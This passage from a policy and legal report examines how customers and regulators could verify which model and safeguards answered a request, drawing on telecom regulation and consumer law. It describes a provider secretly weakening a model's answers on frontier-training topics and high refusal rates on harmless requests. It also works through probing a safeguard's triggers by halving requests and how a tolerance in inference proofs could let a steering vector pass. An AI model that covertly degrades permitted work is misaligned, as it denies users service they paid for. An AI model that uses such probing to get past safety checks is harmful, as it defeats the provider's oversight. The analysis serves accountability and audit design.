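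Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection withstands an attack. They also did not measure models spread over several computers, where they expect the problem to be harder. Attestation also shifts the customer's trust to the chip maker, whose keys and internal software must be secure. Providers that use other chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, cannot use NVIDIA's system.

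The signed hash covers the software present at launch, but a model's weights often load later. To prove which weights and hidden instructions were used, the software itself has to check them and report the result. If the software can accept a steering vector while running, an attestation that it started does not rule out that the provider used one. Classifiers may run on separate machines, each of which needs its own attestation. The answer also has to carry a signature from a key that only the attested machine holds. Otherwise, a provider could show the customer an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

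Someone also has to inspect the software, because a hash is of little use if nobody knows what the program does. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend open-source components. A developer that keeps its serving software secret could instead let an auditor examine it and publish only the approved hashes.

Commercial versions of this technology mostly protect customers' secrets. Microsoft and Google rent out confidential computers that hide a model and its users' data from the cloud operator. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has handled some iPhone requests since 2024, is closer to what a model customer needs. The phone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. A model provider could use the same arrangement to show which build answered a request.

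### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check which model ran without relying on a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that a computation using those weights produced the answer, and the customer's software can check that proof. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies producing the proof as the bottleneck, since checking one takes little computation.

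*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured how long zkLLM, an earlier system, takes to prove and check a computation by a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Proving took 388.3 seconds and checking took 2.36 seconds. The paper's own scheme needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation and 12.44 milliseconds to check it. It saves time by revealing only selected values from the computation. However, the proof includes the weights involved, which the developer of a closed model might not want to reveal.

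Other systems divide up the work or offer weaker guarantees. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many computers can work at once. Each proof is about 6.9 kilobytes, but the paper reports that size only for layers far narrower than those of leading models. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.97% to the time that Llama 2 takes to answer. It measures how well the scheme resists particular attacks, but does not prove that the scheme catches every kind of cheating.

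Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to cover much more of the served system. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing words, then runs the model normally. Afterwards, a separate program proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation were correct. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, one check misses it with probability 1 − σ, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. A provider could keep generating proofs until it got a lucky selection. Song therefore allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires

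2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰.

For σ = 0.5, k must be at least 104. Song uses 105 checks for each of three groups, or 315 in all. Lowering σ to 0.1 raises the total to 2,073 checks and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

The default setting is σ = 0.5, so a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money go well beyond this limit. Sending a request to a cheaper model, for example, makes practically the whole computation wrong. But the threshold is less suited to detecting changes that save no money. A steering vector added at a single layer would alter a small part of the computation, so it could pass at the default setting.

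Proving is still expensive. Proving an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about 25 cents, far more than the answer itself. This version used 153 checks and relies on random numbers from outside the provider, and Song has not yet completed the formal argument that it keeps everything hidden. A test with a 30-billion-weight model on ordinary serving software took only 1.49 seconds, but it proved less and made some of the weights public.

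An auditor could reduce the computation by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers that customers have already received. Because a proof fails for an answer from a much cheaper model, the auditor would recognize nearly any switched answer in the sample. If 5% of answers were switched, 59 proofs from the small model would take about 7 GPU-hours. If 0.03% were switched, the 9,985 proofs would take about 1,250 GPU-hours. Proofs from a frontier model would take far more.

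A proof also does not cover programs the provider has not committed to. Song excludes external classifiers unless the provider commits to them separately. A commitment alone does not show that the committed model is the one the developer tested and advertised. Somebody has to link the commitment to the product's name, for example by including the commitment in the system card.

### Signed receipts and inspection of logs

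A signed receipt is much simpler. The developer signs a short statement containing the model's name and hashes of the request and the answer. Anyone with the developer's public key can confirm that the developer signed the statement and nobody has changed it since. The extra computing is negligible, but Song objects that the signature comes from the party whose honesty is in doubt.

The objection is much weaker for resellers. A reseller cannot forge the developer's signature, so it cannot pass off a cheap model's answer as Claude's. The developer would have to issue receipts, and the reseller would have to pass them on with any instructions it had added, or the hash of the request would not match. Some resellers would refuse, but customers could treat a missing receipt as a warning. For the resellers that failed the identity checks, receipts would probably achieve more than attestation, since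 a small relay business does not run the model and so has no hardware to attest.

An auditor who inspects a provider's logs can find false entries in the routing record if other records contradict them. Suppose the named model uses four times as much GPU time per answer as a substitute, and the routing record lists the named model for every answer. If the substitute actually answered 20% of requests, total GPU time would be 15% lower than the routing record implies, which an auditor might notice. Switching 0.03% of requests would reduce GPU time by only about 0.02%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

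An auditor with enough access can also rerun individual requests, which *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes from comparing only the overall pattern of answers. If the provider has saved the random seed (the number that determines the model's "random" choices), the genuine model should reproduce nearly the same answer. The auditor needs the seed, the model's weights, and the full text of the request, including its hidden instructions. An API customer never has all three for a closed model, but an auditor working inside the company could. The provider would have to store customers' conversations, which is a serious drawback for privacy.

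The methods cover different parts of the served system:

| Part | Attestation | Proof of the kind Song describes | Developer's receipt | Logs and reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | If the attested software checks them | Yes, within the tolerance | Developer's word | Yes, for rerun requests |
| Hidden instructions | If the attested software reports them | Yes | Developer's word | Yes, if stored |
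| Classifiers and filters | If their machines are attested too | Only with a separate commitment | Developer's word | If logged, or if the auditor reruns them |
| Small changes while running | If the software rules them out | May fall within the tolerance | Developer's word | If the rerun leaves them out and the answers differ |

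## Where a model service differs from a network

The duties of equal treatment and disclosure developed in the regulation of railways, telephone lines and cables, which carry other people's goods and messages. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence, a US Justice Department official, called the comparison between telephone networks and language models useful but "highly imperfect". Lawrence described networks as "merely passive pipes", while a model produces the content.

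### An answer has no original

A network should deliver what the sender put in. If x is the message sent and y the message received, the network has worked when y = x, and anyone with recordings from both ends can check. Comcast's critics caught the company this way. A model can give many acceptable answers to the same request, so the customer receives one draw from a range of possible answers:

y ~ P(· | x),

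where P(· | x) gives the probability of each answer to request x. For a closed model, only the provider can run the system that produces these probabilities. A single disappointing answer may come from a weaker model or from bad luck.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to its stronger Mythos model, and Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson's April paper lists ordinary causes that would look the same from outside, such as a shortage of capacity during a training run or a change in users' tasks. The developers had no equivalent of a recording from the other end of a network connection to settle the matter.

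However, regulators have long supervised services that have no original to compare against. A telephone repair has no correct length, so the Bell companies' regulators compared repair times across many customers, and the statistical tests for models compare answers in much the same way. A model service also has another kind of original, the build that the provider promised to run. A record or a proof can identify that build even if nobody knows what the answer should have been.

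Auditors can check parts of some answers directly. For *Generative AI* (2026), the French telecom regulator Arcep and a government center for digital expertise examined whether the links that chatbots cite lead to real pages and whether the cited sources support the answers. A false citation is evidence of a bad answer, but it doesn't show that a different model answered, because the named model can produce false citations too. A duty to run the named system would therefore be workable, unlike a duty to give the right answer.

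### A specification that keeps changing

A broadband line sold at 100 megabits per second will usually have the same specification a year later. Lawrence points out that telephone networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade, while OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years.

Safeguards can change even faster. Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5 in July 2026 and loosened the biology classifier in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported a cut of about 85% in biology blocks. Anthropic's September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, made the narrower claim that the classifier fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In it, Anthropic also predicted about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code.

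An auditor who tests one customer's service on Monday and another's on Friday could mistake an update for discrimination. If an update on Wednesday lowers the refusal rate from 10% to 4%, the auditor will find a gap of six points between two customers whom the provider treated alike. Besanson's audit design avoids this by sending identical requests through the provider's app and its API at the same time on the same day. The auditor repeats the comparison over several months, so that a temporary shortage does not look like a lasting policy.

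Rapid change is a bigger problem for fixed standards, which an auditor needs to catch a substitution that affects everyone. A standard based on Fable 5's refusals in June would have been out of date in July. A regulator could slow the changes by requiring advance notice of each one, but then Anthropic might have had to wait before blocking the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. A duty to log each change as it happens would avoid that delay. Customers could find out when their service changed and test it again, though they would not get the stability of a telephone line.

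### Neutral toward content or toward customers

The EU's open internet regulation of 2015 requires internet providers to treat traffic equally, regardless of sender, receiver or content. Arcep argued in January 2026 that this principle should extend to generative AI, which has become a new gateway to the internet. A search engine offers a list of links, while a chatbot gives one answer built from a few selected sources. An AI agent may also choose a shop or booking service for the user, possibly because of a commercial partnership. Arcep's chair, Laure de La Raudière, compares such an agent to a newsagent who summarizes the paper, orders the customer's train tickets and decides what else to show them.

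Arcep wants European AI rules to reaffirm the open internet and AI services to connect with websites through open protocols. It also recommends fair terms for using other people's content, enforcement of existing laws such as the Digital Markets Act, services that outsiders can assess, and more control for users. Most of this would protect users' choice of sources and services. Outside assessment could also cover which model wrote an answer, but Arcep is mainly concerned with what AI lets people see and do online.

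Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, doubts that net neutrality applies directly to AI. According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), she told an Internet Governance Forum session that AI systems are inherently non-neutral. At the same session, Arcep's Sandrine Elmi Hersi argued for extending non-discrimination to AI infrastructure and the selection of content.

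Mielli is right about content. Developers train models to prefer some answers and refuse some requests, and a model that treated questions about nerve gas like questions about bread would be dangerous. But a provider can still be neutral toward its customers. If P(y | x, c) is the probability that customer c gets answer y to request x, equal treatment requires

P(y | x, c) = P(y | x, c′)

for any two comparable customers c and c′. The provider remains free to decide how the model handles each kind of request, as long as it handles that request alike for both customers.

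This reply is incomplete because a provider can harm particular customers without identifying them, by weakening its answers to questions that mainly those customers ask. Anthropic planned to do this with questions about training frontier models. Comcast likewise interfered with a type of traffic, BitTorrent, rather than with named users. Network regulators could address this by requiring equal treatment of all lawful content. Regulators cannot impose that rule on a model that is supposed to refuse dangerous requests, so they would have to examine the reasons for each restriction.

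### Access tiers for vetted users

Some providers openly give vetted customers abilities that other customers do not get. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach in April as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI divided its Daybreak program for cybersecurity defenders into two tiers in August. Anthropic takes a similar approach with Fable and Mythos. Since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations have been able to apply for Mythos through security and life sciences programs.

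| Access | Model | Relevant safeguards | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | General customers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Relaxed for defensive security work | Approved defenders |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Specialist models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber | Relaxed for advanced work, such as testing exploits | Defenders with separate approval |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | Same weights as Mythos 5.2 | Strict | General customers |
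| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Same weights as Fable 5.2 | Relaxed for approved work | Approved security and biomedical organizations |

A telephone company rarely needs to know what a customer will do with a line, but a model's provider sometimes does. In one test described in Anthropic's system card, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert and using Mythos 5, designed ways to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. The sample was tiny and the task was beneficial, but a model that can partly replace scarce expertise could also help someone who wants to cause harm. An approved laboratory and an anonymous account are therefore not similarly situated, and a duty of equal treatment should allow for the difference.

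Different treatment is easier to justify when any customer can qualify for the better treatment. OpenAI may suspend a customer's whole organization if it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity on its API. A customer that attaches a separate identifier to each of its users can limit the suspension to the user responsible. The rule may hurt a small app maker that has not done this, but the app maker can fix the problem and appeal.

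Restrictions on what vetted customers may build are harder to assess. OpenAI tells approved users not to enable Daybreak for customer-facing applications or third-party access. A security firm can use it on systems it has permission to test, but cannot build it into a product for sale. OpenAI has its own code-scanning tool in a Codex plugin, so the rule might also protect that tool from competition.

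Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans customers' code and suggests patches, has run on Mythos 5.1 since September. At that time, only certain American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's verification program for security work did not yet include any Mythos model. A rival European scanner would have had to use Fable 5.1, which could look for vulnerabilities in code but redirected some other tasks, such as scanning compiled programs, to an Opus model. Anthropic could argue that the stronger model is safer in Claude Security than behind an open API because Claude Security limits what its users can do. That would justify requiring rivals to build in the same limits, but not denying Mythos 5.1 to a rival that had done so.

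### Keeping the safety exception narrow

Telephone companies also used safety to justify keeping competitors out. AT&T forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines and defended the ban as protection for the network. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC struck down the ban because it covered harmless devices too. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it, and in the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. According to Lawrence, the number of equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972.

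The 2026 proposals differ in how much room they leave for such excuses. Besanson's exception for "abuse prevention" is loose, because a provider could count any breach of its terms as abuse, including developing a competing model. The exceptions in Ramzanali and Rajan's draft, such as those for foreign adversaries and malicious activity, are narrower and do not seem to cover an American start-up that wants help with pretraining.

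Anthropic has cited both national security and the danger of speeding up less careful developers as reasons for restricting help with frontier model development. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson gave the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their own chips. The national security reason would fit the draft's exception for foreign adversaries. But the classifier flags requests by topic, so it also affects American customers, whom the exception would not cover.

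An appendix to Besanson's paper suggests a way to weigh these claims. Let W be the market's value to customers and companies under open release, and E the expected damage to the public. A restriction prevents a share G of the damage but costs the market L. Society's total is W − E under open release and W − L − (1 − G)E under the restriction. The restriction is therefore worthwhile when

GE > L.

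Besanson's printed formula adds the remaining damage instead of subtracting it, which contradicts the paper's own explanation, so the version here corrects the sign.

Suppose E is $100 million, and a restriction prevents 60% of the damage at a cost of $20 million, which makes it worth $40 million more than open release. If an exception for vetted competitors lowers the share prevented to 58% and the cost to $5 million, the narrower restriction is worth $53 million more than open release. A regulator should therefore compare a restriction with narrower ones as well as with open release. The numbers will often be guesses, but a provider that has to estimate them cannot justify a restriction just by citing safety.

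Besanson intends the three requirements for restricted models to distinguish genuine safeguards from foreclosure "disguised as safety", but none of them measures G. A provider could publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable need and describe a path to release, even if the restriction prevented almost no harm. The audit of partners is the most useful of the three because it can reveal a commercial motive. Anthropic's first dozen or so partners for Mythos Preview included its competitors Google and Microsoft, which is some evidence against such a motive.

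The EU's open internet regulation has stricter conditions. An internet provider may manage traffic only in a transparent and proportionate way, on technical rather than commercial grounds, and for no longer than necessary. A rule for AI could adopt similar conditions and require an AI provider's own commercial products to meet them too.

Some restrictions serve both safety and commerce. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, because distillers had used such edits to extract the thinking. Existing accounts keep the option for now, though Anthropic has said that the change will apply to everyone on future models. Anthropic calls distillation a safety risk because someone could release the copied abilities without safeguards, but copying also threatens its business. A regulator could ask how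 much copying the restriction prevents and how long new customers will have fewer options than old ones, without having to decide which motive was stronger.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards because users can probe a visible one. A provider could use the same argument against any disclosure duty. According to the statement that Willison reproduces, a hidden safeguard can also cover a narrower range of requests, which let Anthropic release the model sooner with "very few false positives".

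Suppose an attacker's request contains 64 phrases, and one of them triggers a safeguard. If the service announces every trigger, the attacker can send half the phrases, see whether a notice appears, and keep halving the half that contains the trigger. This takes six requests, because 2⁶ = 64. Now suppose that the service secretly weakens its answers, so that they work 50% of the time instead of 80%. To identify the weakened half with 99% confidence, the attacker needs about

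n = 2.33² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 25

answers from each half, or 300 answers over six rounds.

In this example, secrecy means that probing takes 50 times as many requests, which gives the provider more chances to notice an account that sends many similar ones. But a determined attacker can still send the 300 requests needed, so secrecy mainly delays the attack. An honest engineer who asks a question only once is worse off than the attacker.

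The argument is much weaker for safeguards that block requests. If a classifier blocks a model from writing an exploit, the attacker can see that the request was blocked whether or not the law requires a notice.

Anthropic made the safeguard visible after the outcry in June, but visible safeguards have drawbacks too. According to its revised system card, the company had prioritized the robustness and coverage of Fable's classifiers to launch sooner, and would improve their precision later. In the meantime, more harmless requests fell back to another model.

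Too much disclosure can also help attackers. An attacker with a copy of a safety classifier could test any number of phrasings on a private computer without the provider noticing. This risk applies to Hadia Elminiawi's suggestion at the Internet Governance Forum that requiring open-source safety guardrails might be more feasible than requiring fully open models.

One compromise is to tell auditors more than users. Users would get a notice with a broad reason, and only auditors would see the classifier's thresholds, test results and detailed rules. Anthropic already gives some outside groups more access than the public. Under an EU code of practice, it adds an invisible watermark to text from its newer models, but so far it offers the detector only to eligible organizations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers. It also gives some outside evaluators versions of its models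 without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests.

Telling only auditors about Fable 5's hidden measure would not have been enough. A regulator could have judged whether the measure was reasonable, but an engineer who received a weakened answer would still have had no warning.

### Unreleased models

Strict equivalence of inputs would require a laboratory to use its models on the same terms and timetable as its customers. This is a problem because laboratories use their own models before selling them. Anthropic, for example, reports "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before its release, including work on Claude Code and on software for evaluating models.

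Let I(t) be the set of systems that a laboratory uses on day t, and S(t) the set that outsiders can buy. If the duty covers all internal use, it requires

I(t) ⊆ S(t) for every t,

meaning that outsiders can buy everything the laboratory uses. A laboratory has to run a model in order to test it, so the model belongs to I(t) from the first day of testing. The laboratory would have to offer it for sale that day, before finding out whether it was dangerous.

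In August 2026, for example, Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model because it reached a critical level of hacking ability during safety testing. Under strict equivalence, a competitor could have demanded Astra during those tests. Competitors could also have demanded the "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, from which Anthropic had removed safeguards to measure how much harm the model could do.

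A laboratory could also achieve equality by giving up its own use of a model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Jeremy Howard proposed something close to this in June. Under his proposal, the laboratory with the best model would not use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else would have access. This would remove the laboratory's head start in research, but it would also give the most capable model to the people whom access tiers are meant to exclude.

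A narrower duty would cover only what the laboratory sells. If C(t) is the set of systems behind its commercial products, the rule becomes

C(t) ⊆ S(t),

with the same safety conditions for the laboratory's products and for its rivals'. Testing and internal research are outside C(t), so OpenAI could have kept Astra to itself. Claude Security's use of Mythos 5.1 is inside, so Anthropic would have had to offer that model to comparable security products with equivalent limits. Besanson's parity duty already takes roughly this form, because it compares outside API customers with the provider's own products.

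The narrower duty still leaves laboratories with an important advantage, because they can use an unreleased model to develop its successor or improve their own apps. Unused cable does little to help a cable company design its next cable. A regulator concerned about this advantage could require confidential reports on internal use without forcing the laboratory to sell the model.

### Who suffers when safeguards are missing

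A telephone company that repairs a rival's lines slowly harms the rival and its customers, and access law protects the rival. The victim of a model's missing safeguards may be a user in a mental health crisis who gets harmful advice, or someone who has never used the service but is hurt in an attack planned with the model's help.

Competitors may have little reason to complain about missing safeguards. Suppose a provider's own app wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, while a rival receives the model without one classifier and wrongly refuses 1%. Most users will find the rival's app more helpful, so the rival has no commercial reason to report the difference. It would have reason to complain if its safeguards were stricter than the provider's, and the provider could settle that complaint by loosening the rival's safeguards. If enforcement depends on competitors' complaints, a duty of equal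 treatment could weaken safeguards.

A public regulator could enforce the non-discrimination duty by comparing both refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones. Routing records would also help people who are not competitors, such as a hospital that wants to know which model gave it advice. But a provider that removes the same safeguard for everyone still treats its customers equally.

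Telecom law deals with harm to the public through separate duties. Congress requires telephone companies to make lawful wiretaps possible and has set conditions for giving customers' records to the police. Lawrence notes that smaller operators such as U.S. Cellular must also respond to law enforcement requests, and that the system has worked even with many competing firms. A separate duty to maintain AI safeguards could likewise cover both small resellers and large developers, and a regulator could enforce it without showing that any competitor had lost business.

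## Laws against misdescription that need no market power

Buyers have long had legal remedies against sellers who describe one thing and deliver something different. A customer who ordered one model and received another can use these remedies without knowing how the seller treated anyone else. They apply to a two-person reseller as much as to OpenAI, and most of them protect buyers who do not compete with the seller.

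Two examples show how far the rules reach. In both, the company behind the laboratory app pays a host the full price of a named model. In the cheaper-model case, a smaller model answers under that name. In the missing-classifier case, the named model answers, but the host has switched off the safety classifier that normally checks questions about toxins.

### Deception in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive anyone.

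The cheaper-model case easily meets this test. The name on the price list is an express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The missing-classifier case depends on what the seller said or implied about safeguards. If the seller advertised the model with the developer's usual protections, leaving out the classifier could mislead a reasonable buyer. If nobody had mentioned a classifier, the FTC could still call the practice unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh.

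The FTC has pursued a company whose service got worse under an unchanged name. AT&T sold "unlimited" mobile data plans but sharply slowed customers' connections after they used a certain amount of data in a month. The FTC sued in 2014, and AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million.

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so customers usually sue under state laws. In *Kahn v. Anthropic*, two subscribers objected to the claim that Anthropic's Max plans give "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan. The extra usage applied to each five-hour session, but Max subscribers also had weekly limits, which were not 5 or 20 times higher than Pro's. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one Claude model, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 plan gave 6 times. By that calculation, both Max plans gave less weekly usage per dollar than Pro, which costs at most $20 a month.

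On November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found Anthropic's Claude Max advertising plausibly misleading (*ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*). Because customers pay monthly, they could reasonably expect the advertised multiples to apply to a month's use. Anthropic had pointed to an explanation on its website, but Tse noted that it was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

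In the same order, Tse rejected Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription was neither a good nor a service under California's main consumer statute. But he dismissed Karl Kahn's claim under the statute, with permission to amend, because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. The company behind the laboratory app would also have trouble showing personal use.

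Tse's reasoning about disclosure would help a customer who challenged a hidden model change, because page 13 of a system card is at least as hard to find as a help page two links away. Fortune (2026) reported that critics of Fable 5's hidden measure expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. A court might find that expectation reasonable, but the customer would also need to identify a sales claim that the measure made misleading. Fable 5's visible fallback, which Anthropic announced at launch, would be much harder to challenge.

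### Contract and warranty

Nearly every American state has adopted section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which treats a description that forms part of a sale of goods as a warranty that the goods will match it. *You Didn't Get the AI Model You Paid For*, a MarkTechPost commentary that gmagazine reprinted in 2026, points out that an API call is almost certainly a service. General contract law therefore applies instead, and much depends on the wording of the seller's documents.

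The commentary distinguishes between buying a named model and buying a capability. If the laboratory company ordered a model by name, supplying a cheaper one breaches the contract even if its answers are just as good. If the company bought a service that picks a suitable model for each task, switching is part of what it paid for. The code editor Cursor has sold such a router since July 2026 and evaluated it by measuring user satisfaction, which may reflect good answers but is not evidence of which model wrote them.

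In the missing-classifier case, the company would need a contract that mentions the classifier or incorporates a document that does. If the contract lists only the model's name and price, the parties could dispute whether the name includes the safeguards. Buyers can avoid this by listing the safeguards they rely on.

Providers' standard terms usually give them wide powers to change the service. Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to add or remove features and to raise or lower capacity limits, and OpenAI's have allowed it to update its services from time to time. Courts may give such clauses much weight. In *Kahn*, Tse let the breach of contract claim proceed but rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods.

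Such clauses could well cover retiring a model or adjusting a filter. They are a much weaker defense for billing a customer for one model while running another, because the label is still false even if the company has the right to change what it sells. If a competitor sued Anthropic over weakened answers, Anthropic might also reply that the competitor had broken the contract first by using Claude to develop a competing model.

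Even a customer with a strong claim may have little to gain from suing. A simple measure of the loss is

L = εV(p_N − p_S),

where ε is the share of requests that the substitute answered, V the number of tokens the customer bought, p_N the price of the named model and p_S the price of the substitute. Suppose the named model costs $10 per million tokens and the substitute $2. A customer who buys 5 million tokens a month, a fifth of them from the substitute, loses $8 a month. A hundred thousand such customers lose $800,000 a month between them, which is why these disputes tend to become class actions.

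The formula works poorly for a missing classifier because the service may sell for the same price without it. The calculated loss could then be zero even if a user is injured by acting on a dangerous answer. A claim for that injury would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

### European rules on digital services

The EU's Directive 2019/770 requires digital content and digital services sold to consumers to match their description in the contract. They must also have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect of that type of content or service, given public statements by the seller and by firms earlier in the supply chain. These rules often also apply when consumers provide personal data instead of paying.

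The cheaper-model case clearly fails the first requirement if the consumer's contract names a model. In the missing-classifier case, the second requirement may oblige a reseller to provide a safety classifier that the developer has advertised, even if the reseller's own contract omits it. The reseller can avoid this duty by showing, for example, that it did not know of the developer's statement and could not reasonably have known. It can also leave out an expected feature if it specifically tells the consumer before the sale and the consumer expressly and separately agrees, rather than just accepting general terms that mention the omission.

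Article 19 covers changes during a subscription. A seller that wants to go beyond the updates needed to keep the service as promised must meet these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The seller informs the consumer clearly.
- If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the seller gives reasonable advance notice and the consumer may generally cancel within 30 days.

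A silent switch to a cheaper model fails the third condition whatever the contract says about updates. An announced retirement is harder to challenge. The *EU/EEA Consumer Complaint Guide*, an anonymous campaign document, offers template letters for subscribers who lost GPT-4o in February 2026. One letter demands the old model back or a partial refund, citing tests in which the replacement, GPT-5.2, refused 17.7% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 4.0%. If those figures are right, they support an argument that the change made the service worse. But the usual remedy under Article 19 is to cancel and recover money paid for the remaining period, so subscribers could not force OpenAI to keep GPT-4o.

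If a fault becomes apparent during a subscription, the directive also requires the seller to prove that the service conformed to the contract. This greatly helps a consumer who suspects that the wrong model answered, since the seller has the records. It does not help a subscriber who never notices a fault. Nor does it help the laboratory company, because the directive protects only consumers.

### Slamming

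The telephone-law rule against "slamming" addresses a problem closer to model substitution than non-discrimination rules do. In the 1990s, some long-distance companies slammed customers by moving them to their own service without permission. Calls still went through, so many customers found out only from the bill. In 1996, Congress prohibited carriers from changing a customer's chosen carrier without following the FCC's verification procedures.

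The FCC required proof that a customer had agreed to switch carriers, such as a signed form or a recording by an independent verifier. A customer who had not yet paid owed nothing for the first 30 days after an unauthorized switch. If the customer had paid, the slammer owed the original carrier 150% of the charges, and the carrier passed a third of that to the customer. On a $60 bill, the slammer paid $90 and the customer got $30. The FCC also required bills to name the company behind each charge and to point out any new company.

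A slammed customer only had to show that the carrier had been switched without consent, not that the new carrier was dominant, had treated anyone else better or provided worse calls. A similar rule for AI would cover small resellers and model substitutions that affect every customer alike. Anthropic's API already requires a form of consent, since developers must opt in before a fallback model may answer.

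The penalty also dealt with the problem that many switches go unnoticed. If a substitute saves a seller S per million tokens, customers catch a share d of the substitutions, and each one caught costs the seller F per million tokens, cheating stops paying when

dF > S.

Suppose a reseller charges $10 per million tokens and saves $8 by substituting a cheaper model. If it only has to refund the $8 difference when caught, cheating is profitable unless customers catch every case. If it owes 150% of the charge, or $15, cheating becomes unprofitable once customers catch more than 53% of cases. Few customers could catch that many without reliable records, so a rule for AI might need larger penalties.

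The comparison is limited because slamming rules protected a customer's choice of company, and a long-distance carrier could still lease another company's lines without asking. A developer that replaces one of its own models with another is in some ways like that carrier, so a rule for AI would have to protect the choice of model itself. It would also have to define consent as covering the whole served system. Otherwise, a host could remove a safety classifier without asking, as long as it kept the model name the customer had agreed to.

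When a telephone reseller took over a customer without permission, the local telephone company's systems might show no change, because the reseller could share the old carrier's identification code if both used the same underlying network. The FCC called this a soft slam. Similarly, a relay that changes a model's name leaves the customer's records looking normal.

### AI statutes in late 2026

None of the main AI statutes in the EU, California or New York requires a provider to name the model that answered a particular text request. The EU's AI Act comes close with its logging rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and their providers and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. But the act does not list the model's name among the required entries, and most chatbots are not high-risk.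 The EU has also moved to postpone these duties, in most cases to December 2027.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models. It includes details such as the model's architecture, release date and accepted inputs. The laboratory company could learn from this what the named model is supposed to be, but not whether that model answered on Tuesday afternoon.

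Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that adds a standard form for the documentation. One entry on the form is for evidence of the model's authenticity, and the suggested evidence for a hosted service is the web address of the endpoint. That address identifies where a customer sends a request, but the provider can change what runs there. The code's safety chapter is more relevant to missing safeguards, since developers of the most capable models must report their safety measures to the European Commission's AI Office. Customers do not receive a record of whether those measures applied to their requests.

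California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, or about how they manage those risks. If a developer said that a classifier guarded against bioweapons but secretly switched it off, the state attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. The law would not apply to a host that had only bought access to the model, or to a switch to a cheaper model that did not affect catastrophic risk.

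New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither law treats an ordinary model switch as an incident.

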